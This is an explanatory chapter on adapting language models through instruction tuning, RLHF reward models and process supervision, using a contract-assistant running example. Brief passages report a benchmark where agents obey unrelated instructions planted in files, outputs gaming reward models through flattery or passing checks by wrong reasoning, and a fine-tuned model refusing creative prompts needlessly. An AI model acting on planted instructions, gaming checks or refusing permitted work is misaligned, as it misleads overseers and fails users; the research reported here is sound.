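# Fitting Large Language Models to Specific Applications: Instruction Tuning, RLHF and Process Supervision

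## General models, specific applications and three kinds of training signal

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but doesn't fit it to a particular task. They then turn it into a legal research assistant, a coding agent or a tutor, mostly by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of material. Researchers call this second phase post-training, a term that *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces to OpenAI and the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

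Post-training uses three broad kinds of training signal: examples of good work, people's comparisons between pieces of work, and checks of whether work is correct. Post-training can change a model a good deal. For the second version of its small open model OLMoE Instruct, the Allen Institute for AI redid the post-training but kept most of the original training. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

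### From predicting text to answering questions

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens. If the three tokens of a short answer get probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.36. Next-token training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers inside the network, so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. A model trained only in this way is called a base model.

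A base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it continues text when the user wants an answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of asking one for the capital of France. The output may well be "What is the capital of Germany?", since quiz questions on the web tend to come in lists. Lambert reports a real case in which he gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, followed by a mention of the governor of Florida, fragments of old news and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

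Much of the vocabulary for changing such behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output, given the prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. For a simple chat question, a rollout is one prompt and one reply, but for an agent that uses tools it can be long. Lambert cites a production run at Microsoft AI in which the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Trainers usually also keep a frozen copy of the initial policy, called the reference model, to measure how much training has changed the policy.

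### What it means to fit an application

A model is aligned to an application when it does the work to its users' standard. For example, lawyers and buyers who ask an assistant about their company's contracts want the right figure, a citation to the right clause, and a plain admission when the contract does not cover the point. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argued for this kind of target over generic helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and included in it the knowledge and skills that the intended purpose requires.

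General safety is a separate goal from fitting a model to an application. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) call doing what people want done "Task Reliability", and separate it from avoiding harm to society and from preventing future systems from pursuing ends hostile to people. A contract assistant could satisfy all the lawyers who use it and still help a stranger write a phishing email. Specialisation can even make a model less safe. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) starts from the case of a model that gained domain expertise through fine-tuning but lost some of its safety training.

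Raw capability is harder to separate from misalignment. Jha and colleagues' definition of Task Reliability counts any shortfall from fully competent work as misalignment. The distinction is still useful to a trainer because the remedies differ. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, offered a usable test. A model is capable of a task if prompting, or fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, can bring out the behaviour. It is misaligned with the user's intent if it could identify what the user wanted and produce it, but produced something else.

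Recent measurements support keeping the two apart. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) took 89 command-line tasks and moved a necessary detail from the user's instruction to a file that the agent would come across anyway. They added an unrelated instruction beside it, such as one to create a marker file. Their score multiplies the rate at which an agent used the needed detail by the rate at which it ignored the unrelated instruction. GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the original tasks, the most of any model tested, but scored 23% (0.85 × 0.27) because it usually carried out the unrelated instruction too. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70% and scored 72%. The unrelated instructions were harmless, so this is a narrow measure of overreach. But contracts are full of instructions meant for other people, and an assistant that followed them would be useless even if it read well.

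*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using statistics. Capability explained 43% of the differences between models in identifying the right task on GDPVal and 50% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. A component unrelated to capability explained another 39% on each, though on GDPVal it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

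### Changing the input or changing the weights

The cheapest ways to adapt a model leave its weights unchanged. A developer can put instructions and worked examples in the prompt. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy on a trivia test from 64.3% to 71.2%. With retrieval, a search system also finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In an early test that Türkoğlu describes, a model with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly named 70% of the world leaders of 2016 but only 4% of those of 2018. Swapping in another copy changed the answers without retraining. A contract assistant needs retrieval because the company signs new contracts every week. But retrieval cannot give the model better habits, such as looking for an amendment before quoting the original clause.

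Changing habits of that kind requires changing the model's weights, which developers can do in several ways. One is continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on text from the relevant field. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model whose developers used 200 GB of text for this step. A fifth of it was legal, including statutes, rulings and contracts, and the rest was general, so that the model would keep its general abilities. *PoliLegalLM* (2026) describes continued pretraining as the main way of putting legal knowledge into a model, before any training on how to answer. Few companies own tens of gigabytes of contracts, so a single firm will normally use retrieval to supply this knowledge instead.

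Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of particular example outputs. *One Year of Tinker* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports a case in which SFT raised a small model's tool-use accuracy from 42.9% to 63.2%. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) generates its own outputs (rollouts) instead of copying examples. The rollouts are scored, and the update makes the better ones more likely.

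Any of these methods can update every weight or only a small addition to them. The usual form of addition is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the model computes with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. The saving is easy to work out. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, which together make 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original. Full fine-tuning also has to store gradients and other working data for every weight, and so typically needs about ten times as many chips as running the model does.

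Whether the small update reduces quality depends mainly on how much the model has to learn. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized SFT datasets but did worse when the data exceeded the capacity of the added weights. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The paper's explanation is that a right-or-wrong score on a rollout carries only about one bit of information, whereas an example answer teaches the model something at every token. Ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 update to an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million numbers to store them.

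Some reported gaps between methods result from how the learning rate (the size of each training step) was chosen. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared the methods on two 400-million-weight models that sort prompts into safe and unsafe. Full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional learning rates, but the gap closed when they chose both methods' rates by the same search. They ran that search on only one of the two models, so the result is suggestive for the other.

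### What a trainer could collect

Suppose someone asks the contract assistant how much notice the company must give to end its warehouse lease. Clause 14.2 of the lease originally required sixty days, but a later amendment changed this to ninety. The right answer is ninety days, under clause 14.2 as amended. A trainer who wants more answers like this could gather four things.

| What the trainer collects | For the lease question | Training that uses it |
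|---|---|---|
| Example answers | A lawyer writes out the correct answer with its citation | SFT; instruction tuning when the examples cover many kinds of request |
| Comparisons of two answers | A lawyer reads two correct drafts and picks the one that mentions the amendment | A reward model, which learns to predict such choices, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF); or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model |
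| A check on the final answer | A program looks for "ninety days" and "14.2" | Reinforcement learning with outcome supervision |
| A check on each step | A reviewer marks each move: right lease, right clause, no search for amendments | Process supervision |

Of the three kinds of training signal, an example answer carries the most information, but there is a limit to what examples can teach. Verma describes a search agent trained on transcripts of experts who searched, found too little and searched again. The agent learned to write tidy queries, but when a search for a real question returned mediocre results, it answered without searching again. Its developers could not have demonstrated every situation in which a second search is worthwhile.

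Comparisons and checks apply to the policy's own outputs, so they can reward a good move that no lawyer thought to write down. However, padding or flattery can raise a reward model's score, and a program, though unaffected by flattery, may test the wrong thing. For example, a rollout might take "ninety days" from the rent-review clause and then cite 14.2 because that clause has the heading "Termination". It would pass the check on the final answer. A reviewer who marked each step would catch the mistake, but would have to read every step.

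### KL divergence: how far the policy has moved

All this training shifts the policy's probabilities, and trainers need a number for the size of the shift. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take each possible output, divide the policy's probability for it by the reference model's, and take the logarithm. Then average the results, weighting each output by how often the policy produces it. With P for the policy and Q for the reference model, the formula in *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's book, is

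KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose the assistant can reply only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the company may end the lease early. The reference model gives each reply a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. If the policy had moved only to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be about 0.02. A shift four times as large therefore produces about eighteen times the divergence, so small adjustments incur very little penalty.

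The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, so it is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one. Swapping the models in the example changes the answer from 0.37 to 0.51. Lambert, in *Q&A 2*, corrected his own lecture on this point and suggested reading the number as the average extra length of messages that come from P when the code suits Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models agree exactly. There are far too many possible answers to sum over, so trainers estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. In RLHF they usually subtract a multiple of it from the reward, and this KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

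### The usual order of stages

Post-training now usually runs from SFT through preference training to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Lambert, speaking in November 2026, described how this recipe developed. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022 with SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning against that model. By 2024 developers had added more stages, including training with rewards computed by a program. The open Tülu 3 recipe, also from 2024, used about a million example answers and a million preference pairs, but only about ten thousand checkable prompts. In 2025 DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of the process, and went through SFT and reinforcement learning twice.

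In 2026 several developers began to train separate specialists from a shared SFT model, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning. They then merge the specialists by training one final model to match their token probabilities on text that the final model generates. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. Practice still varies a good deal between laboratories. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

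Verma attributes the order to cost. SFT is cheap and stable, while reinforcement learning is fragile, and slow because the policy must finish each attempt before it can be scored. Reinforcement learning also needs attempts that differ in quality. In Verma's first run, every rollout failed, so the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps and the model learned nothing. For the search agent, a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed transcripts was enough to get some attempts past the format check. SFT is not strictly necessary, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, but a company with a small budget will rarely want to do the same.

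Not every application needs every stage. Verma skips preference training when correctness is all that matters and a program can check it, but keeps it for a web agent that deals with users directly. The contract assistant probably needs preference training too, because a program can check its figures and clause numbers, but only the lawyers can say whether they would send the answer to a client.

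## Instruction tuning: learning from example answers

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on many kinds of request, chosen so that the model will also follow requests that were not among the examples. A company with a few hundred good answers and little computing power may do no other post-training.

### How the loss works

Each training example consists of a prompt and an answer. For the contract assistant, the prompt holds the lawyer's question about the warehouse lease, the text of clause 14.2 and the later amendment. The answer is "Ninety days, clause 14.2". At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and training lowers the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, write this loss as follows, for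 a prompt x and an answer y of A tokens:

L = −(1/A) Σ log p(yₐ | x, y₁, …, yₐ₋₁)

Suppose, for simplicity, that the answer has four tokens and the model starts with these probabilities:

| Answer token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| Ninety | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| days | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| clause | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 14.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 0.89. Almost two thirds of it comes from "Ninety", which has a low probability because the original clause gives sixty days. The upward push on each correct token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so "Ninety" gets a push of 0.90 and "days" only 0.05. If training raises the probability of "Ninety" to 0.60 and doesn't change the others, the loss falls to 0.44.

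The prompt's tokens go into the model but don't count toward the loss. Trainers call this masking the prompt. Without it, the model would also learn to write lawyers' questions and lease clauses. With a 2,000-token prompt, the four answer tokens would also make up only 0.2% of the tokens counted in the loss.

Some trainers sum the token losses instead of averaging them. *StatLLaMA* (Zeng and Huang, 2026) defines the loss this way, so a 400-token answer contributes a hundred times as many terms as a four-token one. Both versions give every answer token the same weight, even though a lawyer cares far more about "Ninety" than about "clause".

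The same loss serves several kinds of training, which differ mostly in their data. Continued pretraining has no prompt to mask, so the loss covers every token of a statute or contract. Single-task fine-tuning uses prompts and answers but only one kind of request, such as sorting clauses by type. Google's *Introducing FLAN* (2021) describes the drawback that each task needs many examples and its own stored copy of the weights. Instruction tuning mixes tasks to get one model that handles new tasks. Imitation can use any mix of tasks, but a stronger model writes the answers.

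### FLAN and the test on unseen tasks

Instruction tuning rests on the hope that training a model on some instructions will help it follow others. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tested this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), using a base model with 137 billion weights. They took 62 existing datasets, covering tasks such as translation, summarisation and reading comprehension, and wrote ten instruction templates for each. Some templates reversed the task, so that a dataset for classifying film reviews also produced requests to write a review.

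They then sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. To test the model on a cluster, they trained a fresh copy without any of that cluster's datasets. This is a stricter test than leaving out a single dataset, because training on one translation dataset helps a model with another.

The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. That count uses the template that did best on development data. Performance on unseen clusters generally improved as Wei and colleagues added more training clusters, and had not levelled off at seven. The model did much worse on new tasks when the team trained it on the same inputs and outputs with no instructions, or with only the dataset's name in front.

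Instruction tuning did little to improve FLAN on tasks that already looked like next-token prediction. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of them written as unfinished sentences, FLAN beat its base model on only three.

Wei and colleagues also repeated the experiment with models of different sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion weights. The two largest improved on unseen tasks, but those with 8 billion weights or fewer got worse. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

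Developers now routinely instruction-tune models with far fewer than 8 billion weights, so that size was not a general limit. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on 15,000 instructions in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). Its score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers, rose from 38.8% to 50.5%. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness rather than held-out task types, so this gain doesn't directly contradict the FLAN result.

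### Where the examples come from

FLAN's data came from research datasets, and its answers were often just a word or a label. People who use an assistant want fuller answers, which someone has to write. OpenAI paid contractors to write them for InstructGPT, and volunteers wrote the conversations in the Open Assistant dataset. An assistant for legal contracts would need lawyers to write its example answers, which soon becomes expensive.

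Having a model write the examples is cheaper. Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, started with 175 tasks written by people. GPT-3 wrote similar instructions and then answers to them, and a filter removed near-duplicates. GPT-3 was then trained on the remaining examples, so no stronger model was involved. Stanford's Alpaca project used a similar method to train a smaller LLaMA model to imitate a stronger OpenAI model, which wrote 52,000 examples. Zeng and Huang warn that data of this kind tends to be repetitive and uniform in style.

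Much of the data may also be unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues looked for the examples most useful to a particular model. They paired each example with the most similar other one in the dataset, then measured the model's loss on the answer with and without that neighbour in the prompt. A worked example in the prompt should lower the loss. If the loss rose instead, say from 0.9 to 1.2, they took the difference of 0.3 as a sign that the model was weak at that kind of request. They kept the examples with the highest differences.

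Fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B on the top 1% of the Alpaca data (520 examples) gave better results than using the full dataset. The average over four standard benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 56.2, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 27.8 to 39.5. With the WizardLM dataset, using the top 1% raised each score by less than a point. In direct comparisons with the model trained on all the data, models trained on 10% or 15% of it did better than the one trained on 1%.

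The large gain probably reflects both the amount of poor material in Alpaca and the quality of the selection method. The method also gives high scores to examples with no close neighbour, because an irrelevant example in the prompt tends to hurt performance. Jiang and colleagues count this as a benefit because it keeps the selection varied, but an odd or badly written example could score well for the same reason. The models were also old by the time of the study. I would not treat the 1% as a target for a company, and the safer lesson is to read through the existing examples before paying for more.

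### Does it only bring out what pretraining taught?

If 520 examples can do the work of 52,000, perhaps instruction tuning teaches very little. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, made the best-known argument for this view, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining.
2. What it still has to learn is which format and style to use with people.
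3. A style takes few examples to learn.
4. A small set of good examples should therefore be enough to make a good assistant.

To test the last step, the researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples and called the result LIMA. They took 750 examples from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves, keeping the answers uniform in style and the questions varied. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46% and Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

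Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. With a model of 7 billion weights, filtering the answers for quality raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale, and training on varied questions gave better results than training on uniform ones. Increasing the number of examples up to sixteenfold made no difference.

This is good evidence for the fourth step, at least for chat. But it supports the first two only indirectly, because a hypothesis can predict a result correctly and still be wrong about the reason. The 43% includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4 in the other 57%. Most of the prompts asked for advice, explanation or creative writing, where much of what people judge is style.

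In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenged the second step, the claim that only format and style remain to be learned, with tasks that have right answers. They trained several models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several facts. Accuracy kept rising roughly as a power of the number of examples, so each doubling of the examples multiplied accuracy by about the same factor.

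They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of such problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the two sets of answers using the prompt from the LIMA study, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. On the questions needing several facts, though, the judge favoured the more accurate model. I find the GSM8K result the most damaging to the original argument, because it casts doubt on both the conclusion and the measure used to reach it.

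An analysis of the wrong answers found that formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling well beyond that point. The hypothesis therefore seems to hold for style but not for mathematics.

A defender can answer that a rising score does not show a new ability. The base model might already have been able to do the arithmetic, with the examples only making it do so more reliably. Settling this requires a definition of "superficial", and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed one. They measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights:

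C(T at score δ | θ) = the smallest len(P) such that P, using the weights θ, scores at least δ on task T

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added weights. If a short program is enough, the model must already have had most of the information. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the team tried many programs and reported the shortest that worked, though shorter ones could exist.

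Some of the programs were tiny. One of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, while the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's score on a standard measure of English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

The last few points cost far more. The base version of SmolLM3, a model of three billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4% only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the space needed to store all its weights. Its developers' own post-training reached 82.8%, which no program in the study achieved from the base model. (That post-training included GSM8K's training problems, which probably accounts for part of the gap.)

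*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reaches a different answer by counting as superficial only what a change to the model's output layer can achieve. It finds that alignment for safety is largely superficial, but that changing the output layer does not fully account for the gains in mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to restrict the definition to one layer, and that training only this layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate.

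I think the evidence supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. A base model often needs very little extra information to do a task decently, but doing it as well as possible can take a lot of training. For the contract assistant, a hundred examples might be enough to teach the citation format. Teaching it to look for amendments every time would probably take more, and the company should measure progress on this by counting correct answers rather than asking which answer reads better.

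### Asserting what the model does not know

Another problem arises when the example answers contain facts that the model never learned. Suppose a lawyer writes "Ninety days" from memory and the amendment is missing from the prompt. Training still pushes the model to give "Ninety" a high probability. The model can do so by memorising this one lease, or by becoming more inclined to give a specific figure whenever someone asks about notice. The example doesn't reward the model for admitting that the documents don't settle the point. Training on a stronger model's answers carries the same risk on a larger scale, since those answers will be full of facts that the weaker model lacks.

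Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model each question many times, varying the examples in the prompt, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different proportions of unknown facts.

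The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. If training stopped early, they did almost no harm, because the model had hardly learned any of them. With longer training, accuracy on new test questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)

For a dataset that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives 39.8% when the model has learned 90% of the known facts and 10% of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned everything. The last stretch of training therefore improves the training loss but lowers the result by more than three points. The best examples were facts that the base model got right only some of the time. Training on these gave 43.6%, against 40.5% for facts it always got right.

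Researchers disagree about why training on new facts makes a model less accurate on facts it had already learned. Many had assumed that the model learns to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the loss. Their model's accuracy on previously learned facts fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones, but hardly fell when they left the new facts out. They then trained on invented facts about two kinds of name. Realistic names, such as a made-up city, caused more forgetting as their number grew, while random strings of letters and digits caused almost none, even with a million facts. If the model had simply learned to guess, both kinds should have caused similar forgetting, so they concluded that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

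Their test covers only questions that the model could once answer. A contract assistant also gets questions it could never have answered, and the habit explanation has some support for these. According to earlier work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar examples were answered in their training data. If those answers were confident, the model's will be too. Both mechanisms could well be at work.

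The obvious remedy is to remove unsupported claims from the examples. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in 3,468 conversations into single claims and questioned the base model, Qwen3-4B, about each one. They counted a claim as known if the model could recall it when the question was worded differently. Another model then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it was left.

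In the most direct test, they kept the prompts and the number of refusals the same and changed only the share of known claims. When the trained models wrote short biographies of 500 people, the results were as follows:

| Known claims in the training answers | Claims supported by evidence | Refusals | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 |
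| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 |

The model trained only on known claims was more accurate, but it refused far more often and produced fewer true statements overall. Going from none to half made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that a partial clean-up may not help much. The answers also differed somewhat in length, which Becker and colleagues could not control. On a separate test of following instructions, the model trained on their standard rewritten data refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, where such caution made no sense.

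This problem is easier to avoid in an assistant that works from retrieved documents, because its training examples can include the evidence. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing training answers that went beyond the retrieved text made a model more faithful to retrieved text. For the contract assistant, that means putting the amendment in the prompt whenever the answer relies on it, and including some examples where the correct response is that the documents don't contain the answer.

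### Errors on situations outside the examples

During SFT, the model predicts each token of an example answer given the correct tokens before it. In use, it has to continue from its own output. If it makes an early mistake, it may reach a situation the examples never covered, where it is more likely to make another.

Mistakes can add up quickly. Suppose an agent reviewing a contract takes 50 steps and has a 1% chance of going wrong at each. If it always recovers at once, it will make 0.5 bad steps on average. If it never recovers, it has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of completing all 50 steps without a mistake, and the expected number of bad steps rises to about 11. With 100 steps, that number is about 37, so doubling the length of the task more than triples the number of bad steps. Real agents fall between these extremes, depending on how often they notice a mistake.

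Expert examples teach little about noticing mistakes because experts make few of them. If a lawyer demonstrating a search of the company's files opens the right lease, the agent has no example of opening the wrong one, seeing that the address doesn't match and going back. Verma's search agent failed in a similar way when it answered from mediocre results without searching again.

In the LIMA project, for example, all 1,000 training examples were single questions with single answers. In 6 out of 10 longer conversations, the model failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations to the training data, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. So a few examples can fix a known gap. Predicting the gaps is harder, so trainers also use on-policy data, meaning outputs from the current model. They can let the assistant try real questions,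 find where it goes wrong and have lawyers write the correct next step from there.

### Results in specialised fields

Zeng and Huang built a statistics assistant from Llama 3.2 3B and compared several training sequences. Those that started from the base model never produced useful statistical reasoning, even after the team added its own instruction tuning and preference training. The one that worked started from Meta's instruction-tuned version, and the final round of training on specific tasks had to be very light to avoid damaging the model's existing abilities. This evidence comes from one small model, but a company with a modest dataset would be wise to start from an instruction-tuned model too.

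Pak and Barati Farimani (2026), in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, made the same choice for industrial 3D printing. They further trained instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen on about 50 million tokens from journal articles, then instruction-tuned them on images paired with text written by another model. Their models scored more than 90% on questions of general knowledge about the field. Such a score is hard to interpret without the original model's score, obtained with an equally good prompt, for comparison.

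Jeong and colleagues made this comparison in medicine in 2024. They paired seven medical language models with the general models they were built from, and chose the best prompt for each model separately. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in only 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The rest were statistical ties. Much of the specialised training was continued pretraining on medical text, so the result is better evidence about adding knowledge than about teaching behaviour. It still suggests that a comparison can mislead when the specialised model gets a carefully tuned prompt and the general one gets a careless prompt.

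With LearnLM, Google aimed to change how a model behaves as a tutor. Because teachers disagree about what good tutoring looks like, Google trained the model to follow instructions on how to teach instead of training it in a single style. It added examples to Gemini's post-training in which the prompt includes such instructions, such as guiding the student without giving away the answer, and the reply follows them. In late 2024 Google reported that expert raters preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by an average of 31%, to Claude 3.5 by 11% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model on which it was based, by 13%. These figures are average strengths of preference, not win rates. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative because it comes closest to isolating the effect of the added training.

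A classroom trial followed in 2025, with 165 students who used the mathematics platform Eedi at five British secondary schools. LearnLM drafted messages to students, and human tutors checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most a character or two changed. Students helped by LearnLM then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those helped by human tutors alone. The trial was small and exploratory, and the tutors could catch LearnLM's mistakes. No group used ordinary Gemini, so the 5.5-point difference can't be attributed specifically to the teaching examples.

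## Reward models: turning comparisons into a score

The lawyers who will use the contract assistant may not have time to write example answers, but they can quickly say which of two drafts they would rather send. A reward model learns from many such choices to score any draft. Trainers can then score thousands of the policy's outputs without asking a lawyer about each one.

### Why people compare answers instead of grading them

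A trainer could instead ask raters to score each draft out of seven, but a score depends on what the rater considers an ordinary answer, which differs between people and can drift over an afternoon. In a comparison, the other draft provides the baseline. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes comparisons as less biased and more consistent than ratings, but adds that each one carries little information. "A is better" provides at most one bit and doesn't show whether A is good.

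In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, once individually and once side by side in pairs. The two sets of scores gave inconsistent rankings in 58% of 500 comparisons.

The same problem can affect model judges. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured how well two judges agreed about two traits of written advice. Their verdicts correlated at 0.71 when they compared answers and at 0.36 when they scored each answer separately. A reliable result would take about seven judge calls per answer with separate scores, versus 1.6 with comparisons. Separate scores were already more reliable for general quality, so the advantage of comparisons depends on what the judges are assessing.

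*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that comparing two answers side by side magnifies unimportant differences in tone or style. Preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

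P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large lead gives a probability close to 1.

Liu, Shi and Sun, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), describe how trainers usually build such a model. They take a language model, remove the layer that assigns probabilities to tokens, and add one that produces a single number. LLaMA 7B, for example, represents a prompt and answer as 4,096 numbers, and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. Training then adjusts the whole network to reduce this loss:

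L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Draft A of the answer about the warehouse lease gives ninety days under clause 14.2 and mentions the amendment, while draft B leaves the amendment out. If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that a lawyer picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the lawyer picks A, and about 1.17 if the lawyer picks B.

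| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the actual choice | Loss | Push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

As in SFT, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to the preferred response, so a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect on training.

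How trainers combine several raters' choices also affects the score gap the model learns. If seven lawyers out of ten pick A and the trainer uses all ten choices, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 0.7 probability that A is preferred, which means a score gap of about 0.85. If the trainer keeps only the majority vote, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, just as it would after a unanimous vote.

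### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

Adding 10 to the scores of both lease drafts leaves the difference at 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. A trainer could also add 10 to the score of every answer about leases and subtract 3 from the score of every answer about insurance without changing the fit to the data, because raters only compare answers to the same question. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that comparisons fix the reward only up to a shift that can differ for every prompt. Collecting more of these comparisons doesn't remove this uncertainty.

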